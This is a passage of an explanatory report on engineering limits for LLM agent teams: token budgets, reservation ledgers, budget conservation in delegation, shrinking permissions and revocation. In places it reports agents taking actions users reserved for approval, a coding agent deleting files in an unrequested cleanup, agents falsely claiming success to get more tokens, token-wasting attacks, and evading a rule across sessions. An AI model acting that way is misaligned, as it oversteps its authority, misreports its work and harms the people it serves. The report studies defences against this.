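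The order of the rows is less certain than the numbers suggest. A second person sorted the same reports independently, and the two agreed only moderately. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected from chance alone. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the mechanism, *κ* was 0.44. Many reports fit more than one row. If a developer turns off retries and the framework ignores the setting, for example, the result is both a retry loop and an ignored setting.

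The raters did much better at classifying each report as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request, agreeing on 89.4 percent of cases (*κ* = 0.837). However, this agreement doesn't fully support the count of 63 confirmed overruns. The two bug labels cover 82 of the 110 reports, and Khan reached 63 through a separate grouping that nobody can reproduce from the labels alone.

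The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects. It doesn't show how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly for having overruns and didn't count the runs that stayed within budget. LangChain projects account for 33 of the reports, perhaps only because many people use them. Khan also examined 20 popular projects chosen without budget keywords and found similar reports in 12, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from the choice of projects. However, a single person rated these reports, often from little more than the title and first comment.

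### Four ways to stop spending

The full cost of a call is known only once the call ends, so engineers use four kinds of control, which differ in how much they let agents overspend.

The weakest spending control is an alert. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes alerts that notify the customer when spending reaches a chosen amount but don't stop requests. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the agents can keep spending all weekend.

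A counter between calls adds up the cost so far and blocks the next call once the total passes the cap. The overrun is usually no more than the cost of the last call, although that call can be large. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that does this for each developer in a company. The cap also depends on the counter working. If the gateway can't reach its database of past spending, it lets requests through by default and logs a warning, but administrators can set it to block them instead.

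Before sending a call, the gateway reserves the most tokens that the call could use. This reservation, *q*, is the number of tokens in the request plus the longest reply allowed. If *q* exceeds the remaining budget, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise it sends the call, deducts the number of tokens actually used, *c*, and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget. As long as *c* ≤ *q* for every call, the total can't exceed the cap. Suppose the purchasing team has used 98,000 of its 100,000 tokens and the next request contains 4,000 tokens, with up to 4,000 more for the reply. The gateway refuses the call because it would have to reserve 8,000 tokens and only 2,000 remain.

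*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for software that runs long-lived agents, distinguishes reserving part of a budget for a call from only checking that the call will fit. A check sets no tokens aside, so two agents running at once could both pass it by counting the same tokens. When a call breaks off, the system releases the reservation if it can establish that the call never started. If the call may have run and no better measurement exists, the system charges the full amount.

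Finally, the provider can enforce a cap, which agents can't avoid by going around the company's gateway, but it may take effect late. Stephen and Babar (2026) report in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the delay for Google's Gemini models is about ten minutes, and that customers are responsible for any excess in that time. An agent that spends a dollar a minute would overrun the cap by about $10, and a thousand such agents would overrun it by about $10,000.

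Provider caps are also coarse. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes monthly caps for one service in one project, which can't divide a job's budget among its agents. If an administrator lifts a cap after it takes effect, the cap won't take effect again that month unless somebody raises the amount. An administrator who lifts a cap in a hurry could therefore leave the project without one for weeks.

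| Method | When it acts | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | After the spending | Unlimited until a person responds |
| Counter between calls | Before the next call | The last call of each running agent |
| Reservation | Before the call | None, if the quote is a true maximum |
| Provider's spending cap | After usage reaches the provider's records | Rate of spending × delay |

Khan tested several of these methods on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Three frameworks limited the number of rounds or turns, and two other tools added up the cost after each call. All five setups exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs, while a program that reserved the cost before each call never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical because the model's randomness was turned off, so they show how each mechanism works but don't measure how often it fails. In 160 more varied runs,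 the reservation program neither exceeded its cap nor refused a call unnecessarily.

Round limits did especially badly in a related test, where spending reached as much as 1,395 percent of the cap. Their designers didn't intend them as spending caps, but Khan included them because the catalogue shows developers using them that way. Khan's own program relies on a feature of the Rust programming language to protect budgets that agents share. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did just as well, so the benefit there came from reserving the cost in advance.

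Companies can combine these caps. AWS recommends enforcing them outside the agent's own loop, with separate limits for each cycle, task and day. It also suggests slowing agents down as they approach a limit, which gives people time to respond before the work stops.

### What a safe estimate costs

A reservation has to cover the worst case, but most calls cost much less. The default method in *Token Budgets* estimates the size of the request from its length in bytes, applies a safety margin and adds the longest reply allowed. It typically reserves four to six times the call's actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median only 2.5, because a minority of calls with much higher ratios raised the mean.

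The unused part of a reservation is returned when the call ends, so a large reservation doesn't raise the bill for a company that pays afterwards. But it can cause needless refusals near the end of a budget. If the purchasing team has 30,000 tokens left and the next call would use 6,000, a reservation of six times that amount is too large. In a trial with a real agent framework, Khan's program completed 22 of 40 tasks under a five-cent cap and refused the other 18. It spent 4.04 cents, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused.

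An adaptive method lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost without slowing the calls. Asking the provider to count the tokens lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added one to two seconds per call. Underestimating is worse than overestimating because it lets spending exceed the cap. A Python simulation with a cruder estimate overspent with two providers even though it reserved budget before every call.

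Models that reason before they answer create a larger gap. Providers bill for the reasoning even if they don't return it, and Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. A limit on reply length may not cover these hidden tokens. Suppose the gateway reserves 4,000 tokens for a request and 2,000 for the reply, and the model uses another 20,000 on hidden reasoning. The call uses 26,000 tokens against a reservation of 6,000. Reserving enough for the worst case would avoid this, but in some tests it meant setting aside 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Khan therefore recommends limiting each call with the provider's own cap on reasoning and controlling the total with reservations.

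Software on the customer's side also depends on the provider to report usage correctly. The catalogue cites four reports of missing or wrong figures in one framework. When Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When the provider reported a fifth, every session exceeded it, by an average of 138 percent. Correcting the records against the true cost after every three calls reduced that average to 23 percent. But this requires prompt billing data, and Google Cloud warns that actual costs can take more than a day to appear.

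### A ledger for the whole job

*Bounded Autonomy* extends reservation from single calls to the parts of a job. Chen, Lyu and colleagues designed it to resist attacks that make agents waste tokens, but the same accounting also limits accidental waste.

Before the run, a trusted program called the Host divides the job into a fixed set of subtasks. Each has a list of permitted tools, a completion test and its own token budget. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't create new ones. The Host opens the next subtask only after checking the state of the outside system, for example in an order record. It ignores the agent's reports of success because the agent could otherwise get more tokens by falsely claiming to have finished.

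Each subtask receives one grant of tokens, and retrying, replanning, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't produce another. To choose the amount, Chen and colleagues look at successful past runs and calculate the smallest starting balance that would have let each one finish. This is more than the tokens used, because the full amount quoted for a call must be available when the call starts. For example, if one call settles at 7,500 tokens and the next is quoted at 14,000 but settles at 9,000, the two calls use 16,500 tokens, but the subtask needs 21,500 to begin with. The Host sets the grant near the top of the range seen in past runs and adds a margin of 2 percent.

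The ledger keeps every token in one of five places:

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*<sub>subtask</sub> + *A*<sub>free</sub> + *A*<sub>recovery</sub>.

*H* is the cap for the whole run, *S* is what the agents have spent, and *P* is what the gateway has reserved for calls that haven't settled. The remaining tokens are in the subtasks' accounts, in a pool of ordinary tokens not yet allocated to a subtask, or in a recovery pool.

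Take a cap of 100,000 tokens with 20,000 set aside for recovery. The Host grants 30,000 to the price search, and the agent then requests a call quoted at 12,000:

| Step | Spent | Reserved | Price search | Free | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Grant | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Reserve | 0 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Settle | 7,500 | 0 | 22,500 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

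The gateway records the reservation before it dispatches the call, so a crash can't erase it. If the call uses 7,500 of the 12,000 reserved tokens, the gateway moves 7,500 to the spent column and returns 4,500 to the price search. It does this before checking the result and releasing it to the agent. Tokens used by a failed call still count as spent. If the outcome is unclear, all 12,000 stay reserved until the gateway can establish what happened.

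The price search now has 22,500 tokens. The gateway would refuse it a call quoted at 25,000, even though the free pool holds 50,000, because those tokens are reserved for work that hasn't started. Once the Host confirms that the search is complete, its remaining tokens return to the free pool.

### A recovery pool that doesn't refill

If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck in a loop, the Host can let it retry using tokens from the recovery pool. If retries used ordinary tokens, an attacker or a confused agent could get a new allowance by failing. The whole run shares one recovery pool, which never refills. In the tests, Chen and colleagues set the pool at 10 percent of the cap and allowed at most three attempts per run.

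Before a new attempt, the Host stops ordinary work and finds out which actions took effect. It keeps those that did, and may retry those that certainly didn't. If it can't tell whether a payment went through, it doesn't let the agent repeat the payment. The new attempt starts from a record of verified facts, without the messages that may have caused the problem.

In the example, an attempt that used 6,000 tokens would leave 14,000 for all later recoveries in the run to share. A successful attempt wouldn't restore the 6,000 tokens or give the price search a new grant.

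A buying agent can also stop halfway because it runs out of tokens, for example after cancelling one order but before placing the next. A company could avoid this by requiring the agent to have enough tokens for both steps before it takes the first.

### Ordinary work and wasted tokens

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark used in the gate experiments. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no ledger, gateway limits or recovery. On ordinary tasks the system made little difference. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76 percent of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens each. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent completed 86 percent of tasks with the system and 83 percent without it, and used 1.4 percent fewer tokens with the system.

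They then made the agents waste tokens in three ways. These are the results for Qwen at the highest intensity:

| Source of waste | Tokens without the system | Reduction with it | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text that stays in the record | 274,700 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | +5 points |

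The system saved the most tokens when a single tool result was enormous. Even that saving may have come as much from the gateway's limit on the size of tool results as from the ledger, because the experiment didn't test them separately. False errors wasted fewer tokens, so there was less to save. With DeepSeek, the savings followed the same pattern, but tasks succeeded less often with the system than without it under the most intense version of each of the three attacks.

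The recovery pool raised the share of tasks the system completed from 21 to 58 percent in runs with misleading text, from 23 to 64 percent in runs with oversized results, and from 31 to 55 percent in runs with false errors. An attacker who can't drive up spending can therefore still stop much of the work, and a cap with no provision for recovery makes that easier. In each group of tests, recovery used less than 40 percent of the tokens set aside for it.

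The guarantee on spending holds only if nobody tampers with the Host or bypasses the gateway, and if the provider enforces the limit on replies and reports usage correctly. Khan found gaps in both enforcement and reporting. If a call costs more than its quote, the gateway ends the run, but only after the excess tokens have been used. The Host also needs reliable access to business records and subtasks defined in advance. The approach therefore suits refunds and bookings better than open-ended research, where agents often discover the subtasks as they work.

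### A cheap call can be an expensive mistake

Even a perfect ledger limits only the amount of work agents do. A request to pay the wrong supplier would use a few hundred tokens, well within budget, so the gateway would send it on.

Lowering the cap doesn't help much. Suppose each wrong payment of €4,000 uses 2,000 tokens, including the text the model has to read. A budget of 100,000 tokens allows 50 such payments, or €200,000. Cutting the budget to 10,000 still allows five, or €20,000, and probably leaves too little for the purchasing team to do its job. A cap low enough to prevent the first wrong payment would also prevent a correct one. Payments need little computation, but a compute cap may still limit agents when a harmful task needs a lot.

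Zhang builds this distinction into the rules for allowing an action. An action that would exceed the budget can be refused, but staying within budget is never enough to permit one. The agent must also have the right to use the tool on that particular resource, and the action must fall within the current task. Zhang notes that correcting the accounts can't undo what an action has done. If the gateway detects after a payment that the call exceeded its token budget, it can charge for the excess, but that doesn't recover the money from the supplier.

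A cap on the money that agents pay out comes closer to limiting the harm. AWS's *SessionLimits* sets the maximum an agent may spend in a payment session, separate from the cost of running the model. With a limit of €5,000, the buyer could make one wrong payment of €4,000 but not a second. The company would still lose the first €4,000. Some harmful actions also involve no payment, such as emailing confidential prices to a competitor, which takes a few hundred tokens.

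## Keeping limits intact when agents delegate

A cap that holds for one agent can fail when two agents share it. Suppose the purchasing team has 40,000 tokens left, and the orchestrator starts the price researcher and the contract checker at the same moment. Each reads a balance of 40,000 and spends 30,000, so together they use 60,000 even though neither exceeds the limit it read.

Programmers call this a race, because the outcome depends on timing. If the price researcher had finished before the contract checker looked, the contract checker would have read 10,000 and stopped.

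### Three sub-agents and one balance

Khan, whose *Token Budgets* supplied the catalogue of overruns, reproduced the race with three sub-agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and sharing a budget of 60 units (100,000 units to the dollar). Each call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69. In the unprotected version, the program checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three sub-agents passed the check before the program had recorded any cost, and all 30 runs went over budget.

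Three protected designs never did, though Khan tested one of them at two budgets:

| Design | Budget | Runs over budget | Sub-agents that got to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Python | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
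| Separate shares, in Rust | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 |

The lock combines the check and the deduction into one step, called an atomic reservation, that no other agent can interrupt. With it, the purchasing team's gateway would deduct 30,000 tokens for the price researcher, leaving 10,000, and refuse the contract checker's request for another 30,000.

In the two rows for separate shares, a budget of 60 gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the 31 the program tried to reserve for a call, so this design stayed within budget only because the sub-agents did no work. With a budget of 100, all the sub-agents finished, using 69 units in total, but the unprotected version would also have stayed within 100. As in Khan's retry-loop test, the 30 runs of each design were nearly identical, so they provide little evidence of how often the race happens.

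Khan's separate shares use a feature of Rust that lets a programmer declare a value the program can use only once. When an orchestrator splits such a budget among its workers, the original no longer exists. Before the program runs, the compiler rejects any code that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after the split. Khan translated the unprotected design into Rust three ways, and none compiled. A lock protects the budget just as well, but only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere.

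The compiler can check only one program, so agents spread over several machines still need a shared service to track the remaining budget. Capping the total also doesn't ensure that the agents divide it sensibly. When Khan ran four sub-agents against a common pool of five cents, they spent a total of 4.00 cents, but one made eleven calls and another only two. A fast price researcher could use up the money that a slower contract checker needs.

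### The conservation rule

Giving each worker its own share avoids this, provided the shares add up. The conservation rule is that budgets given to sub-agents may not add up to more than the parent's budget. With *B* for the parent's budget and *b*<sub>i</sub> for the share of worker *i*, Ye and Tan write it as

∑ *b*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *B*.

This isn't quite enough if the parent spends tokens too. An orchestrator with 100,000 tokens could give 30,000 to each of three workers and satisfy the rule. If it then used 15,000 itself on planning and reading their reports, the team could reach 105,000. The parent's own spending, *c*, has to go into the sum:

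*c* + ∑ *b*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *B*.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this stronger rule keeps a whole tree of agents within budget. A worker with no sub-agents can't exceed its budget because a hard limit stops it. A parent and its workers together therefore spend at most *c* + ∑ *b*<sub>i</sub>, and so at most *B*. The same argument applies at each level up to the root, however deep the tree is, but it fails if even one worker can overrun its share.

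### A contract for every worker

Ye and Tan built the conservation rule into a larger scheme, *Agent Contracts*, which they published in January 2026. Their paper opens with a report of two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. None of the eight agent frameworks they compared enforced conservation when one agent delegated to another.

In their scheme an orchestrator issues a contract with each piece of work. The contract has seven parts, which for the price researcher might look like this:

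| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input (*I*) | An order for forty office chairs |
| Output (*O*) | A table of offers, with prices and sources |
| Skills (*S*) | Web search, reading the supplier database |
| Resources (*R*) | 45,000 tokens and six searches |
| Time (*T*) | 20 minutes |
| Success criteria (*Φ*) | At least three offers that meet the specification |
| Termination conditions (*Ψ*) | A limit reached, or the job cancelled |

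The orchestrator first reserves part of the token budget, typically 10 to 15 percent, for coordination and surprises. It can divide the rest equally, according to each task's expected difficulty, or in response to workers' requests. With 100,000 tokens, a 10 percent reserve and task difficulties in the ratio 3:2:1, three workers would get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens.

When a worker finishes, its unused tokens join the reserve, so the amount available is

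*B*<sub>reserve</sub> + ∑ (*b*<sub>j</sub> − *c*<sub>j</sub>),

where the sum covers the workers that have finished and *c*<sub>j</sub> is what each one used. If the price researcher needed only 25,000 of its 45,000 tokens, the pool would grow from 10,000 to 30,000. The contract checker could draw on that if the supplier's terms turned out to be long.

### How much the contracts achieved

In the best-known result, Ye and Tan found that pairs of agents working under a contract used 90 percent fewer tokens on average, 3,461 instead of 34,606. In each pair, one agent wrote code and the other reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. The contract limited a pair to three rounds and 50,000 tokens, while pairs without one could go through six rounds and had no token limit. Prompts for the pairs under contract also showed how much they had left as they worked.

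The 50,000-token cap can't have caused this, because no run reached it. The reported variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, was 10.1 million for the runs with contracts. A single run of 50,000 tokens would have contributed

(50,000 − 3,461)² / 70 ≈ 31 million

on its own. The savings must have come from the limits on rounds and calls and from the prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate these. The agents made half as many calls, and the average call used about a fifth as many tokens. A few enormous runs also raised the average for the pairs without contracts, so a typical run probably saved a good deal less than 90 percent.

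Contracts may have reduced the number of problems solved. Pairs with contracts solved 37 of the 70 problems (52.9 percent), compared with 42 (60.0 percent) for pairs without them. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real reduction.

Ye and Tan tested the conservation rule separately, with a researcher, an analyst and a reporter agent working on 50 topics with 100,000 tokens per topic. They report zero violations, but they checked only whether the budgets handed out ever added up to more than the total, and a program that checks the sum before handing them out should always pass. Agents could still overspend their budgets, because the software acts only between calls. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. A 15 percent reserve would not have covered that overrun of 16,000. The team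 could still have stayed within its total, but only if the other agents left some of their shares unused.

The quality of the reports also varied less with contracts, by a factor of 26.7, but most of this difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run reduces the factor to 1.4. In a smaller experiment on 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with contracts used 23 percent fewer tokens for about the same quality, and one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

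In the last experiment, agents solved 50 logic puzzles under contracts that allowed different amounts of time and reasoning. The success rate rose from 70 percent under the most hurried contract to 86 percent under the most generous. However, 26 percent of the hurried runs timed out, which would account for nearly all of their failures. The improvement may be due more to a 30-second deadline than to how much the agents reasoned.

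### Permissions that can only shrink

An orchestrator gives sub-agents access to tools and data as well as tokens, and the matching rule is that a sub-agent should have no permission its parent lacks. Otherwise, an agent with no access to the payroll files could start a sub-agent that can read them.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes an agent's permissions with four sets: the resources it may touch (*R*), the actions it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the pairs of actions it may not combine (*X*). Each role, such as "price researcher", has four sets of its own. When a parent delegates to a role, software outside the model gives the sub-agent

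(*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>).

A sub-agent may do only what both its parent and its role allow, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. No step in the delegation chain can add a permission or drop a prohibition, however long the chain.

Taken literally, this would stop the purchasing team from working, because only the buyer can use the payment tool and the orchestrator has no payment permission to pass on. The company could give the orchestrator the tool, but then one more agent could make a wrong payment. It would be better to separate the right to pass on a permission from the right to use it.

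Muruaga tested the rule on 99 chains of two to eight delegations, and the software gave the expected answer every time, allowing 23 and refusing 76. This confirms that the program follows the formula, but it doesn't show whether agents can still do their work. In 949 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging cases, Muruaga's full set of checks lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve doubtful actions, and by 13.9 points when the software refused them.

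The rule also permits too much, because an orchestrator can give every worker all of its own permissions without breaking it. *CAPMAS* (2026) makes this point about access tokens that holders can restrict but not expand. These tokens prevent a sub-agent from gaining permissions, but they don't determine which ones a task needs. Somebody still has to decide that the price researcher needs the search tool and not the company's email.

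### How a restriction gets lost

Users also set limits in ordinary language. An employee might ask the team to prepare an order for forty chairs but not to place it until she has approved the price. If the orchestrator tells the buyer to "order forty chairs", the buyer has permission to pay and no instruction to wait for her approval.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes "constraint drift", in which a rule may remain in the original prompt and even in the final report but no longer govern the action that matters. The paper describes five ways this happens. A summary can make a rule vaguer, so that "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files". A delegated permission can widen, as when an agent asked to inspect a file ends up editing it. Confidential text can leak into a message or a tool call, an action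 can leave no record of who authorised it, and an agent can drop a rule because the task goes better without it.

Several users of OpenAI's coding agent lost files in July 2026, in at least one case after a handoff. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish said that the model finished his task and then started a cleanup he hadn't requested, in which a sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home directory. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that such deletions were most common when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, and that the deletion was an honest mistake by the model. Sottiaux's account doesn't mention handoffs, so the case is weak evidence for drift. It is better evidence for shrinking permissions, because a sub-agent that could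 write only to the project's folder couldn't have deleted files from the home directory, whatever path it received.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured drift directly, without an attacker. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions, such as sending a payment, for later approval. The agents have the tools to do both the work and the reserved actions. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, and groups of peers did so in 0.7 percent. Teams with a supervisor did so in 11.7 percent, but they also completed 97.1 percent of tasks, compared with 86.1 percent for the peers.

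Unauthorised actions became more common as teams added levels of supervisors, rising from 2.7 percent with one level to 19.8 percent with three. The deeper teams also had more agents, but eight peers working together stayed below one percent, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the rise. Adding levels did not make agents lose the rule more often. More than seven in ten losses occurred at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper teams gave agents more opportunities to act on a task that was already missing the restriction.

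The supervised teams did worst when an expensive model led cheaper workers, an arrangement companies choose to save money. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano as the workers, teams took unauthorised actions in 24.9 percent of tasks. The rate was 1.0 percent when Sol filled every position and averaged about 9 percent when Nano did. As the lead, Sol often failed to pass on the restrictions, but when the workers were also Sol, they usually avoided unauthorised actions anyway. Testing each model separately would not have revealed how poorly the two worked together.

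### Signed rules and the original request

Li and colleagues propose a governance layer outside the agents, so that enforcing the rules doesn't depend on agents repeating them. The layer would turn each important rule into a signed token containing a fingerprint of the original wording, a test that software can run, and the rule's scope, priority, expiry time and version number. The tokens would pass down with the work. Before any critical action, software would check that the agent was working from the current rules, that its delegated permission covered the action, and that the action passed every test. If an orchestrator left out the employee's condition, the buyer's payment would still fail the check.

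They have tested only part of this, and not whether a signed rule survives delegation from one agent to another. They replayed 4,979 recorded runs and checked each message and memory entry for information that the rules said to withhold. In the original runs, 68.9 percent exposed such information somewhere. Filtering only the final answer left the figure at 68.8 percent, because the leaks were in messages between agents. Checking every step reduced it to 5.7 percent, though a replay can't show how agents would have responded to the missing text.

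Xu and colleagues compared two ways of preserving a restriction during delegation. In both, a separate agent first writes a policy that marks each tool as allowed now, allowed after approval or forbidden. This agent sees only the user's request and the list of tools. One defence keeps the policy outside the team and checks every call against it. The other passes the policy down the chain, and each agent may tighten it but not loosen it.

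The second defence stopped every unauthorised action, but it also blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls that the work required and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents couldn't foresee what their workers would need, so they tightened the limits far too much. Checking against the original policy blocked at most 3.5 percent of the required calls and reduced unauthorised actions with every combination of models, though not to zero. The software automatically approved every request for confirmation in these tests, so a company with a person answering them might do better, though this would take up that person's time.

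This suggests that agents shouldn't decide how much to shrink permissions, though it doesn't refute the rule that permissions may only shrink. The purchasing company could fix the tools for each role in advance and have the gateway check payments against the employee's own words, whatever the orchestrator told the buyer. Signed rules might work similarly, since the governance layer writes them, but that remains to be tested.

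### What the task has already touched

So far, permissions have shrunk only when one agent delegates to another. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design that Cloudflare published in 2026, also shrinks them as the work proceeds. At the start of a task, software takes an approved template for that kind of task and removes any permission that the requester or the agent service lacks. The result is a ceiling for the whole task, including every sub-agent. A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can then lower that ceiling but never raise it.

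Suppose the contract checker asks to read a confidential supplier contract. Under company policy, once an agent reads such a contract, no agent on the task may send email or fill in forms on outside websites. The gateway fetches the contract but withholds it from the checker until every enforcement point, in the gateway and on the network, has cancelled work that relied on the old permissions and confirmed that the new ones are in force.

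The agents work in parallel, so without the wait, the contract checker could pass a confidential price to the price researcher, which could email it to a competitor before the email tool closed. The team can still place its order if the policy allows one restricted channel, such as an order form with fixed fields and an approved recipient.

No one, not even a manager, can restore the lost permissions while the task is running, so work that needs them has to start as a new task. The order of the work therefore matters. If the contract checker reads the contract before the price researcher has written to the other suppliers, the researcher can no longer write to them. Silverlock accepts that a coarse policy will block harmless work, and suggests using the refusals to improve the template for later tasks.

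Silverlock offers the model as a reference architecture and reports no tests of it. It also assumes that each task has a single, fixed source of authority. If two employees with different permissions share one team of agents, it is unclear what the agents may tell each of them, and Silverlock doesn't claim to solve this.

### Sub-agents that start more sub-agents

The conservation rule handles this case well for tokens, because each new level of agents must stay within the share of the level above it. Permission to start agents can be limited too. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend their own abilities, an agent may be allowed to start no helpers, only helpers that end when the call that created them returns, or helpers that persist. If an agent asks for a helper with more permissions than its own, the software refuses the whole request instead of trimming it, so no helper starts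 work with fewer permissions than its parent expected. L3M's guarantee about permissions covers the entire tree, but its guarantee about budgets covers only one batch of loans at a time.

Revoking a permission should also revoke every permission delegated from it. *AgentCap* (2026) checks the whole chain at every use, from the sub-agent making the request back to the original grant, and rejects the request if anyone has revoked a link. Its rules also limit how many times agents may pass a permission on. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also limits the depth of delegation and extends each revocation to all descendant permissions.

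Dividing up a token budget does little to prevent wrong payments, because making a payment uses few tokens. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) therefore applies conservation to the probability of harm. Agents may start as many helpers as their compute allows, but the system deducts from a shared risk budget whenever a helper gains the power to do something irreversible. If the company accepts a 2 percent chance of a wrong payment per job, and each buyer has a 1 percent chance of making one, the team can have two buyers and as many researchers as its compute allows. This limit is reliable only if the 1 percent estimate is accurate.

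### A new identity after a restart

Returning unused budget is safe only if the worker has really stopped. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) gives an example that translates easily to payments. The company authorises two payments, and the orchestrator assigns one each to workers A and B. Worker A doesn't answer in time, so the orchestrator assumes it has crashed, takes back its allowance and gives it to worker C. But A was only slow, so all three workers pay, although the allowances never added up to more than two.

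The remedy is to keep A's allowance reserved until the system establishes what A did, as the ledger described earlier does for a call with an unclear outcome. The job may then have to wait, or finish with only one payment when it could have made two.

Restoring an agent from a saved copy can also erase its record of what it has spent. If engineers restore an agent from a checkpoint made before it spent 30,000 tokens, its own record will show those tokens as unspent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) frames this as conserving authority when agents are replaced, copied or rolled back. A rollback must not renew the budget, and the system must cut off the old agent before its successor takes over. Both requirements are easier to meet if the budget belongs to the job and the balance is stored outside the agents, where a restart can't reset it.

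Prohibitions that depend on an agent's history are harder to carry over. Muruaga's software can stop an agent from reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider, but it keeps that history only for one session. Muruaga acknowledges that an agent can evade the rule by reading the file in one session and sending the email in the next. Silverlock attaches the history to the data. Confidential information can enter a new task only with a label at least as strict as its source's, so the new task starts with reduced permissions.

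### Work for another organisation's agent

Suppose the price researcher asks a supplier's agent to prepare a quote, and that agent needs to look up the order in the company's database. The company can give it an access token that works for one order and one hour. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two kinds of token, Macaroons and Biscuit, that suit this because any holder can add restrictions but nobody can remove them. The supplier's agent could pass a narrower token to a helper of its own, and the company's database could check it without trusting the supplier. A common alternative, OAuth Token Exchange, records who is acting for whom, but Muruaga points out that such a record doesn't by itself reduce anyone's permissions.

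These tokens protect only the systems that check them. The supplier's agent runs on the supplier's computers, with the supplier's tools and budget, so the company's gateway can't count the model tokens it uses or refuse its calls. An instruction not to share the order is therefore a soft limit, even if the company has signed it. The company can set a hard limit only on what it sends out. The supplier needs to know that the order is for forty chairs, but it doesn't need the prices its competitors offered.

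## Whether limiting compute limits what agents can do

When a supplier's agent prepares a quote, the purchasing team benefits from work that its own token budget doesn't cover. Groups of agents can also gain abilities from one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) gives the example of a financial report that no single agent in a group could produce. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator writes up the result. A cap limits how much compute such a group can use, but whether it also limits what the group can do depends on how the agents acquire their abilities and how much compute the unwanted task needs.

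### Four routes

Abilities can spread through a group in four ways, and a compute cap affects some of them much more than others:

| Route | Example | Effect of a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing tools or permissions | The contract checker marks an order as approved, and the buyer pays | Almost none, because this takes a few hundred tokens |
| Passing on skills or code | The price researcher saves a program that other agents run | Limits writing the program but hardly limits using it |
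| Pooling small budgets | Ten agents spend their separate allowances on one problem | Effective only if a single cap covers all ten |
| Spawning copies | The orchestrator starts fifty price researchers | Effective if the copies draw on the orchestrator's budget |

Suppose the price researcher uses 50,000 tokens to write a program that fills in suppliers' order forms, and each later use takes 500 tokens. An agent with a budget of 10,000 tokens could not have written the program but can run it 20 times. The program uses no tokens while it runs, so limiting it would require a separate cap on processor time.

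Pooling works best when agents can attempt a problem separately. If one run has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs succeeds is 64 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>), though somebody still has to recognise the right answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing compute among separate attempts helped most on questions that models answered without tools, and least on tasks where each action changes the environment for the next.

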